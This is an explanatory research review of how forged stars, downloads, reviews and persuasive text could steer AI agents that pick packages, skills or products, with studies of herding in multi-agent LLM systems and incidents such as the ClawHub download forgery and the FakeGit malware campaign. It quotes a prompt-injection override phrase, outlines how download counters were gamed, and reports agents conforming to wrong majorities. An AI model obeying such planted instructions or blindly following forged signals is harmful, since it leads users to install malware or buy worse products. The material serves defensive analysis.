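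Summaries could then pass the effect on to people, perhaps in a stronger form. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases, and that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The study didn't involve planted reviews, and a good summariser could just as well dilute one fake among many honest reviews. Replacing one, five and then twenty of fifty real reviews with fakes would show which effect is larger.

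### Hidden instructions are a different problem

A review can also contain an order to the model, such as to ignore its previous instructions and recommend product Y. Placing instructions in a text to make a model depart from its task is called prompt injection. Persuasion instead gives the model false evidence for the task the user set. "Everyone in my family loves this toaster" would be fine in a review if it were true, but an order to recommend the toaster would not be, even if the toaster were excellent.

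Some texts do both, like the tool descriptions that mixed praise with an instruction to use the tool.

A defence can stop prompt injection without stopping persuasion. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a product recommender in which an isolated model reads each review separately and may only fill in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A second step combines the results and recommends the top products. An instruction hidden in one review can't affect how the system reads any other review or product. It can still get every category ticked for its own product, but the paper notes that an ordinary favourable review can do the same.

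Suppose 30 of a toaster's 50 honest reviews, or 60%, call it easy to use. Under this design, one planted review can raise the share to at most 60.8%, whatever it says. But 50 planted reviews can raise it to 80%, even if none contains an instruction.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as style. Wan and colleagues changed references and tone, which add little to the facts in a paragraph. "This is the most popular choice among customers" is a factual claim that would be useful if it were true, and so is the claim that a product is discounted. A model can consistently ignore an objective tone and act on a claim of popularity, but it is a mistake to rely on a seller's claim that the model has no way to check.

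The effect of wording also depends on how much other information the model has. In the experiment on disputed questions, the model had hundreds of words of argument on each side to weigh against a style edit. In the coffee machine experiment, the added sentence was a sizeable part of a short description, and the effect shrank on longer Amazon listings. Lukassen and colleagues found that for typed decision models, most cues mainly changed verdicts the model was already unsure about. Persuasive wording should therefore help most when there is little else to read and, as in ABxLab, the options are nearly equal.

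In Ni's experiment, a confident note caused many errors on questions the model almost never got wrong without it, so close calls don't explain everything. The results may also depend partly on the choice of model. Ni cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With differences that large, two careful experiments on different models can reach opposite conclusions about whether confident prose works.

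## What happens when many agents follow the same popularity count?

When an agent installs a package, the download count rises by one, and the next agent sees the higher number. An early lead can keep growing this way even if no later agent would have preferred the package when judging for itself. This is called a cascade, a run of choices in which each agent follows earlier ones and disregards its own judgement.

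### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can form even if everyone reasons correctly. In the model, people choose one after another. Each has an equally reliable private signal about which option is better, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. If the evidence is equal on both sides, they flip a coin.

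Suppose agents choose this way between two spreadsheet packages, and each agent's own quick inspection identifies the better one 70% of the time. The first agent follows its inspection, so the second can infer what the first found. If the second agent's inspection agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, it has one finding for each package and flips a coin.

If the first two agents chose the same package, the third will follow them whatever its own inspection shows. A contrary finding cancels out only the first agent's choice, and the second agent's choice is still some evidence, even though it may have come from a coin flip. The fourth agent knows that the third would have followed regardless, so it learns nothing from the third's choice and follows too, as does everyone after it. If the first two agents chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as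 the first.

| First two choices | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both the better package | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) | 59.5% |
| Both the worse package | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) | 19.5% |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 2 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 2 | 21% |

Since a split only restarts the process, the chance of settling on the worse package is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7%. So a thousand agents in a cascade are right about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than one agent alone. If they could see each other's findings, a majority vote among 11 of them would be right 92% of the time.

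Suppose a forger plants one fake choice of the worse package at the start, and everyone takes it for an honest one. The first real agent picks the worse package if its inspection favours it (30%), or if its inspection favours the better one but the coin flip that breaks the tie picks the worse one (35%). Either outcome starts a cascade. In the remaining 35% of cases, the agent picks the better package, which cancels the planted choice, and the usual 24.7% risk applies. In total, 73.6% of runs settle on the worse package. With two planted choices, the cascade starts before the first real agent arrives, so every run settles on the worse package.

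Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. In this example, one published test that favoured the better package and was as reliable as a single agent's inspection would be enough to make the next agent rely on its own inspection again.

### What people did in Music Lab

The best-known experiment on cascades among people is Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero. They ran the experiment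 twice, first with the songs in random positions on a grid and then, in the worlds with counts, in a list sorted by downloads.

When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and it was harder to predict which songs would win. Both effects were stronger in the sorted list. The songs people downloaded most without seeing counts rarely did badly, and the ones they downloaded least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

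The sorted list mixes the effect of a count with the effect of being at the top. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes one later experiment in which ranking added more to unpredictability than social influence did, and another that found no social influence. The counts seem to have worked mainly by directing attention. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it.

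That gives good songs a chance to recover, and many did. Van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half was closer to what people chose without seeing download counts.

van de Rijt also gives a condition for when errors last. A group stays with the worse option only if the next person picks it with a probability at least as high as the share of earlier people who did. Suppose 15% of people would pick an option on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick it. If the next people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd, 55% of them will pick it, which lowers the share that later people see, and the lead melts away. Real people tend to behave like this. In a laboratory test of the cascade model, when about 90% of earlier guesses were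 wrong, only 77% of the next guesses were, although following the crowd would often have been the rational choice.

Salganik and Watts tested forged counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In an experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the songs' popularity ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs tended to recover. In van de Rijt's reanalysis, the song moved from first place to last drew 75 downloads from later participants in one world and 99 in the other, compared with 74 and 58 for the song moved from last to first.

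### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted Music Lab for language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music, and picked four songs from the 48 titles. It then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In the worlds with popularity counts, agents saw the counts both when picking songs and when deciding whether to recommend them, and each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

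Each model had 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of them, agents saw the counts beside titles in random order, and in the other eight, they saw the counts beside titles sorted by count. Across 13 models, there were 168,480 agents.

The main results use two measures. Divergence from independent judgement compares each song's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, *pᵢ*, with its share in the independent world, *qᵢ*:

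divergence = sum over all songs of *pᵢ* × log(*pᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ*)

It is zero if the shares are identical. Unpredictability compares the worlds with one another. Here *pᵢⱼ* is song *i*'s share in world *j*, and *pᵢₖ* is its share in world *k*:

unpredictability = average of |*pᵢⱼ* − *pᵢₖ*| over all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds

The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when counts were shown, and four times when songs were also sorted by count. Sorting increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models, but the ratio fell because sorting increased people's divergence by a larger factor.

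Divergence grows faster than the change in shares, so a ninefold difference in divergence is less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose there were only two songs, and each got half the recommendations when counts were absent. If adding counts changed the split to 60–40, a split of 79–21 would have nine times the divergence, but the shift in shares would be about three times as large.

Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 in the sorted worlds and 0.0028 without counts. To make two typical sorted worlds match, 57% of the recommendations in one would have to go to different songs, compared with 7% without counts.

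Models that reason before answering did much better. Models that don't diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models when counts were shown, and 3.2 times as far with sorting. In the sorted worlds, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in these worlds, but not when the order was random.

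Divergence also fell as models' scores on a general capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.85 in the sorted worlds. Most of the reasoning models also had high scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. Either way, newer models probably herd less on a task this simple, as Hashemi and colleagues also expect.

### The first 30 agents

The researchers also tested how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the roughly 690 agents that followed. The table compares this with how well songs' shares matched those in the independent world. All figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

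| Population | Match with independent world, counts shown | Match with independent world, sorted | First 30 and later choices, counts shown | First 30 and later choices, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
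| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

For every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices in the sorted worlds better than the songs' independent appeal did. With counts alone, this was true of every model except GPT-5. Some of the match would arise without influence, because early and late agents run on the same model and like similar songs. That could explain much of GPT-5's result, but not Gemma 3 4B's. Its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, though that ranking had little to do with what the model chose on its own.

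For most models, errors didn't reliably shrink during a run. Between the first and second halves of each run, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and in the sorted worlds the average change was close to zero. This matters less for the best models, because their choices hadn't moved far from the independent ranking. Longer runs might have shown some correction.

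Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding but didn't eliminate it. Average divergence in the sorted worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75, while unpredictability fell only slightly.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The models and the people did different tasks. People chose how many songs by real bands to try, listened to them, and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics without audio and recommended songs to others. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, and the comparison among models is more trustworthy than any ratio between models and people.

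Each population ran on a single model, so its agents differed only in their assigned personas. Real registries serve people and agents built on many models. Different models may break ties differently, which could weaken a cascade, but models that all tend to pick the option with the higher count would still reinforce one another's choices.

The agents' behaviour at the first step was also fairly reasonable. A title such as "Plastic Moons" gives very little information about a song, so a recommendation from an agent that has read the lyrics is useful. An agent choosing which of 48 skills to open based on their names and short descriptions is in a similar position. As in the cascade model, each choice can make sense while the group learns very little.

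### Agents that answer one another

Conformity also appears when agents see each other's opinions instead of a cumulative count. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents with two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others currently supported and stated its own opinion. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the agents' choices well:

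chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead, from −1 (nobody supports it) to 1 (everyone does), *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning. Tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time. If everyone else holds the other opinion, it picks its own only 4% of the time, and the group can stay stuck with about 94% of agents holding the less preferred opinion. With *β* below 1, this can't happen, and the group drifts back to its preference, as the people in van de Rijt's study did.

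For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The figure was 60% for the Gemini model tested and 30% for the ChatGPT model.

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found something similar with factual questions. Groups that started mostly right converged on the right answer, and groups that started mostly wrong settled on the wrong one. Increasing the group from six agents to 24 made no difference. Mixing different models didn't help either. On questions that invite common misconceptions, mixed groups scored 0.60 to 0.66, while their best member alone scored 0.71 to 0.77. A correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one correct answer among the others' wrong ones cut conformity from 37% to 9%, but those questions were about the lengths of lines, and the right answer was obvious.

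A group of agents can settle on a wrong answer even if most of them started with the right one. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven closely connected agents judging a claim about spiders. Four began with the right answer, at about 60% confidence. After three rounds, the group had settled on the wrong answer, with one agent 80% confident in it.

Some reports of herding may be exaggerated. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment that showed a model how many other agents had picked each answer. Leading models identified what the researchers were testing, and herding shrank or vanished when agents had to infer each other's views from a discussion. Music Lab is a famous experiment, so some models may have identified it as well. But software registries do show totals, so agents choosing software see the format that produced stronger herding.

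### What a forged early lead might achieve

All the counts in the song experiment were genuine, and no published experiment appears to have measured how many fake recommendations it takes to make a weak song win. The closest test is by Wu and colleagues (2025), who artificially made some options look popular on a simulated question-and-answer site. According to Hashemi and colleagues' summary, models' choices shifted towards those options.

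The set-up of the song experiment suggests why timing matters. An agent can recommend a song only once, so after 30 agents no song has more than 30 recommendations, and 31 fakes are certain to put any song in the lead. After 720 agents, it could take several hundred. A forger who buys early therefore needs far fewer fakes, and if later agents follow the early ranking, their honest choices can keep the song ahead without the forger buying more.

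This advantage is largest where every item is new. A package can't overtake a competitor that has a million downloads by adding 31 fake ones, but new skills mostly compete with other new skills. In Saha and colleagues' model of ClawHub, early downloads also raise a skill's search ranking more than later ones do.

Among people, faking early popularity has brought a quick gain that often fades. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* recounts an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave a first upvote to randomly chosen comments on a news site similar to Reddit, and later readers were more likely to upvote them. Van de Rijt describes another experiment, in which Kickstarter projects with four planted donations later got about eight times as many donations as projects with none. But they didn't do significantly better than projects with one planted donation, and no more of them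 reached their funding goal. The 50 stars bought in Shen and Sood's experiment had no detectable effect on downloads.

Planted popularity doesn't always change models' choices either. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), a first upvote on a comment about longer library hours had no effect, because the model upvoted the comment every time, even when it started with a downvote. We can therefore infer little from this result about choices between competing packages. GPT-5's choices in the sorted worlds are a more relevant limit, since they still mostly followed the songs' independent appeal. A forger would probably gain much less from agents like GPT-5 than from the small, cheap models.

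Removing the fakes later may not undo their effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 running on Gemma 3 27B, and the group kept the planted opinion after those agents left. But on renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In a registry, agents that follow a forged lead add genuine downloads, so once enough agents have followed it, deleting the fake downloads leaves most of the lead in place.

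Package download counts may also be less self-correcting than the counts in either song experiment. People heard a song before downloading it, and the agents read the lyrics before recommending it, so they could reject a bad song before adding to its count. A package's download count rises before the agent runs the software, and it doesn't fall if the software fails.

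## What does it cost to forge stars, downloads and reviews?

In the song experiment, 31 fake recommendations could have put any song in the lead after the first 30 agents. In July 2024, one seller would have charged $3.72 for 31 GitHub stars. Fake downloads can cost almost nothing, while a convincing fake Amazon review costs about as much as the product. The costs differ mainly because platforms require an account for a star, a request for a download, and a purchase for a verified review.

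### Stars

Each GitHub account can star a repository only once, so a forger needs many accounts or many willing people. Merchants sell stars in batches, developers trade them in exchange groups, and some companies give gifts to anyone who stars their project, all of which GitHub's rules forbid.

The largest count comes from He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026. They searched public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a month of one another. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories.

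Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so not all of those repositories had bought stars. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars making up over half of the new stars, and where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars. That left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

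Nobody has a full list of fake stars to test such a method against, but two checks support it. The method flagged 81% of the 847 repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of all the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. Some of the flagged repositories that remain may be false alarms.

The campaigns gained momentum in 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, the peak month, 3,499 repositories had campaigns, about one in six (16.66%) of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. Flagged stars are only about 1% of all stars in the data, so a randomly chosen star is very probably genuine.

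Most of these repositories were probably bait for malware. The names of the deleted ones often contained words like "crack", "bot" and "hack", which suggests they posed as pirated software, cryptocurrency tools or game cheats. One repository, whose code stole cryptocurrency, had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were suspected fakes. At the lowest market price, those 109 stars would have cost about $11. Of 580 surviving repositories the researchers examined, 22.6% were spam or phishing, 16.6% were AI projects and 13.1% were blockchain projects.

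Few of the repositories would have reached an agent through a package registry. Only 229 were linked to published packages. Of those 738 packages, 70% had no other package in the registry depending on them. The security company Socket added the detector to its product, which raised an alert for 283 of two million customer software inventories. But the data end in 2024, before ClawHub and similar skill registries grew large, so they are weak evidence of the current risk to agents that install skills.

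### How long bought stars help

He et al. also modelled how a repository's fake stars in one month relate to its real stars later. They estimated that doubling the fake stars went with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after, while doubling the real stars went with 29% more the next month. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the fake stars caused either change. Maintainers of weak projects may be more likely to buy stars, and those projects may lose attention because they are weak. A short benefit is enough for malware, since 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days.

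### What sellers charge

The seven sellers listed in the paper asked between $0.10 and $1.62 per star in July 2024, with minimum orders of 20 to 100. They promised delivery times from "instant" to 30 days. The typical library recommended by a language model has about 5,500 stars, which would cost between $550 and $8,910 at those prices.

Prices differ partly because some stars last longer than others. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of stars that cost €0.08 each, but which GitHub detected and removed within a month. Stars from accounts less prone to detection cost €0.80. Shen and Sood bought the cheap kind in May 2023, 50 per package, and all of them came from accounts created about three weeks earlier.

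GitHub removes fake stars unevenly. In He and colleagues' data, one repository still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars after a year. It looked like a machine learning project at first, but its owner added a link to malware six months after creating it. An agent that checked the code before then would have found nothing wrong, and the stars would still have been there when the link appeared.

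A sudden burst of stars doesn't prove that someone bought them. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) checked frameworks for building AI agents for suspicious stars. Its warning signs were new accounts, empty profiles and bursts of at least 50 stars in an hour. For one framework, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. But a burst for AutoGPT, an early agent, came when its demo was popular, which could have attracted many real people at once.

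### Downloads

A download is a request for a file, and most registries count requests without identifying who made them. PyPI, the main registry for Python, logs the package, version, time and installing program. Users don't have to log in to download a package, so you can't tell from the public count whether 100 requests came from 100 people or from one script. Counting each network address once would help, but everyone in an office may share an address and be counted as one person, and a forger can rent many addresses.

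Swierzy and colleagues found no information that npm, the main JavaScript registry, applies even this kind of limit. They argue that counting each address only once a day would make forgery much harder at little cost to the registry.

Forging downloads therefore mainly requires some computing time. Shen and Sood's script added 481,400 downloads to 4,814 Python packages in six days. A forger promoting one package needs far fewer. *SpellBound* (2020) found that about 94% of npm packages had fewer than 350 downloads a week in February 2020, so a script making 50 requests a day would have put an unused package in the top 6%.

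ClawHub's counter was even easier to forge. In early 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill with a harmless backdoor and gave it more than 4,000 fake downloads. O'Reilly told The Stack, a technology news site, that ClawHub didn't limit the rate of requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

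By March, ClawHub limited how fast anyone could make requests and counted at most one download of a skill per user or address each hour. But Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the company's researchers found another way to reach the counter that bypassed every check. They requested more than 20,000 downloads of their own test skill, and within minutes it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, they recorded about 3,900 runs of the skill in more than 50 cities, including some at several public companies.

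The 3,900 runs may have come from fewer installations, because one agent can run a skill many times. Silverfort also had no comparison skill without fake downloads, so it can't rule out that some people would have found and installed the test skill anyway. The result still shows that a skill with a forged count can quickly reach real machines. This is more worrying than the result of the Python experiment, where extra downloads had no detectable effect. The results may differ because the skill rose to the top of the search results and the Python packages didn't.

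Silverfort tested an agent's choice only informally. The researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked the researchers' skill and explained that it had the highest search score, which partly depends on downloads. They report no trial with a lower download count, so the agent might have picked the skill for its name and description alone. The result is consistent with forged downloads influencing agents through the search score, but the test can't measure how strongly.

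Silverfort reported the problem on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub's team fixed it in under 24 hours. The fix slowed fake downloads but did not prevent them. Under the limit of one an hour, a single address could still add 24 downloads a day and reach the June median of 515 in about three weeks, and twenty addresses could reach it in just over a day. Xiong and Zhang point out that ClawHub's counts built up while the number of skills doubled within a quarter, and that nobody had established whether the counts were valid signals.

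### Signs of activity

A project's maintainer controls much of its history, which a careful developer, or an agent told to distrust stars and downloads, might check instead. Swierzy and colleagues point out that code-sharing sites display the dates of code changes as the maintainer supplies them, so a new project can appear to have years of steady work. Signed changes don't solve this, because the forger is the one signing them. A maintainer can also use a script to open and close issues, the public reports of bugs and requests.

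He and colleagues describe issues and comments as much harder to fake than stars, and the accounts in their data rarely posted any. The two views are consistent if the hard part is making comments look as if they came from many independent users. Most star buyers probably had no reason to try, since stars were enough for their purpose.

Forgers can also inflate a package's number of dependents (the other packages that need it to work), which seems like stronger evidence because someone had to build each one. They do this by publishing the dependents themselves. In 2024, a project called tea.xyz began to reward developers with cryptocurrency according to their packages' impact, which it measured partly by dependents. Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 npm packages, about 2% of the registry, that appeared to exist only to raise this measure of impact. These included 532 of the 1,000 packages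 with the most direct dependents.

None of the fakes remained in the top 1,000 when the researchers also counted indirect dependents, which are packages that rely on another package through one or more others. A forger would have to create an enormous number of packages to compete with software that real projects have built on for years.

Forgery grew quickly once developers could earn the reward. According to Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, developers had uploaded about 15,000 spam packages by April 2024. In November 2025, Amazon researchers found more than 150,000. Publishing a package is free and requires no identity check, so even a very small reward makes it worthwhile to publish another.

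### Reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) provides the best evidence on the price of a fake review. It studied Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020, the researchers identified about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews, though some people and requests appeared in several groups. Research assistants collected about 1,500 of the products between October 2019 and June 2020.

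The reviewer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. Sellers usually ask reviewers to wait ten days before posting. Because the purchase is real, Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase". About 15% of the products also came with a cash payment, averaging $6.24.

The seller gets most of the purchase price back from Amazon, so the true cost of a review is lower than the refund:

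cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon commission) + any cash payment

The study uses rates of 6.56% for sales tax, 2.9% for PayPal's fee and, for many products, 8% for Amazon's fee. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a review costs the seller $15 + $25 × 0.1746, or about $19.40. Each extra sale to an ordinary customer earns the seller $25 − $15 − $2 = $8 after Amazon's fee, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40 and each sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

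So if two products sell at the same price, a bought review is a better investment for the seller whose product is cheaper to make, which may also be the worse product. This reverses Spence's condition that a signal should cost less for those with more of the quality it stands for. The formula also explains why sellers rarely buy bad reviews for competitors. They would have to pay the competitor's full price and get only part of the benefit.

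Raising a product with 100 reviews from 4.3 to 4.4 stars would take 17 fake five-star reviews, which cost about $330 at $19.40 each. The seller needs 41 extra sales to recover the money. The same increase for a product with 5,000 reviews would take 834 fake reviews and cost about $16,200.

### What the reviews achieved

The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled after recruiting began. In the first two weeks, the average rating among new reviews rose by 0.11 stars, and the products' sales rank fell by about 23%, which means they sold more. The rating increase disappeared within two to four weeks, and sales fell after recruiting stopped. But the products kept their better position in search results for at least two months. That could matter more for agents than for people, because position strongly affected the models in ACES.

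Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews. To isolate it, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used a short period when Amazon deleted many reviews. Products that had bought reviews just before the deletions got no such boost, but otherwise behaved like the rest. The published version of *The Market for Fake Reviews* describes the resulting estimate as a large causal effect on sales.

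Most of the products seem to have been worse than their reviews suggested. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. If good sellers had mainly been using fake reviews to get their first customers, later ratings should have stayed high.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. But half the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while half the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A seller could therefore get most of the benefit before losing the reviews.

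### What language models changed

The cost formula doesn't include writing the review. A language model can save the reviewer some time, but it can't supply the real purchase or the account with a believable history that a verified review needs. Even with that help, a review of the $25 product still costs the seller about $19.

The saving is much larger on websites that accept reviews without a purchase. If a person earning $15 an hour takes ten minutes to write a convincing review, the text costs $2.50. A 200-word review is about 270 tokens (word fragments), so at $10 per million tokens a model writes it for about a quarter of a cent. The forger still needs accounts and a way past the website's filters, which now account for nearly all of the cost.

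*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that the cheaper text is also good enough to pass as real, and the automated method in *The Facade of Truth* (2026) can make false comments even more credible. A forger can now give every fake account its own style and story, so filters that look for repeated or clumsy text should catch less. The best price data come from 2019 and 2020, so it is unclear how far market prices have fallen.

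### Prose and repeated web pages

A forger can add a confident tone, a citation or a claim of popularity to their own text without creating an account or buying anything. Filandrianos and colleagues estimate that it would take 63 fake reviews to match one sentence claiming popularity. Those reviews would cost about $1,220 at the price above.

Repetition is almost as cheap. It took three versions of a story to persuade Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. At $10 per million tokens, a model can write three 500-word versions for about two cents and a hundred for 67 cents. Publishing them on free hosting services adds no cost.

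The main remaining difficulty is getting the pages in front of a model. A search engine may rank new websites low or show only one of several similar pages, and a forger can't buy a newspaper's web address for a few cents. Fake text is therefore easiest to use where the forger already has a place in the results, such as a product listing, a skill description or a page on a large website that accepts outside content.

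### What the law adds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalized a rule against fake reviews and testimonials in August 2024. The rule took full effect that October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). Kelley Drye's *FTC warns companies of potential violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) reports that the rule also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot followers, and that penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

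GitHub stars resemble followers, so the rule might cover someone who sells them to promote a business. A package's download count is harder to classify as a measure of social media influence, but forging one could still break other laws, particularly if the package contains malware.

The maximum penalty for a fake review, $53,088, is far larger than the likely gain. If a fake review earns a seller $10 after costs, even a 1 in 5,000 chance of paying that penalty would make it unprofitable on average. But sellers rarely face that chance. On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent its first warning letters under the rule, to ten companies, and gave them five days to respond. DLA Piper (2025) counted only one case up to then in which the agency had alleged a violation, against a company called Growth Cave, and that case focused on false claims about earnings. Benesch's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* (April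 2026) described enforcement as a priority for the agency, but its examples were still warning letters.

Many sellers are also hard for a US agency to reach. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in mainland China. The companies that provide the writing tools also seem to face little risk. DLA Piper reports that the FTC issued an order finding an AI company not responsible for fake reviews, even though the company had earlier settled with the agency.

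The table compares the forging costs. The prices for text assume $10 per million tokens.

| Signal | Price | Scale found | Speed | Risk to the forger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub star | $0.10 to $1.62 in July 2024 | 3.81 million in suspected campaigns, 2019–2024 | Instant to 30 days, according to sellers | GitHub may remove the stars, accounts or repository |
| Package download | Almost nothing | 481,400 in one experiment | Six days | Low, since no account is needed |
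| ClawHub download, before the March 2026 fix | Almost nothing | Over 4,000 and over 20,000 in two demonstrations | Minutes in the larger one | Low until the team closed the openings |
| Dependent package | Almost nothing | Over 150,000 on npm by November 2025 | About 15,000 in the first months of 2024 | The registry may remove the packages |
| Verified Amazon review | About $19 for a $25 product that costs $15 to make | About 1,500 products sampled | About ten days after purchase | Deletion, usually after weeks; a ban; up to $53,088 per violation |
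| Review without a purchase | Under 1 cent for the text, plus an account | No reliable count | Seconds to write | Deletion; up to $53,088 per violation |
| Web page or reworded copy | Under 1 cent for 500 words, plus any hosting | No reliable count | Seconds to write | Search engines may ignore it |

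## Have forged signals misled AI assistants outside the laboratory?

AI assistants have recommended malware and fake shops to researchers who asked them ordinary questions, and a false claim on a single web page has appeared in their answers within a day. But the forgers in these cases mostly faked names and descriptions. It is hard to find a case in which a forged popularity count clearly changed an assistant's answer.

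### FakeGit

FakeGit is a criminal campaign that has spread malware through GitHub for years. Island, a company that sells a secure browser to businesses, traced about 7,600 malicious repositories to roughly 6,600 accounts in its July 2026 report, *AgentBaiting*. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or Model Context Protocol servers.

The attackers copied real projects and real developers' profiles, in one case adding a single digit to a username. They also wrote convincing installation instructions that led to a ZIP file. One such file was advertised as containing 263 tools for the data platform Databricks but held only a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a malicious script disguised as a text file. Running such files installs software that steals saved passwords and active login sessions.

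The stars are the weakest part of the forgery. Island gives star counts for six of its ten example repositories, and they range from 5 to 90. One repository with 63 stars copied the name of a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ на службе хакеров*, calls the campaign's stars fake, but Island mentions only "modest star counts", so some may have come from real people fooled by the attackers. If the attackers did buy them, 63 stars would have cost about $6 at the lowest price of 2024. Four of the six repositories had too few stars for He and colleagues' method to flag a fake-star campaign.

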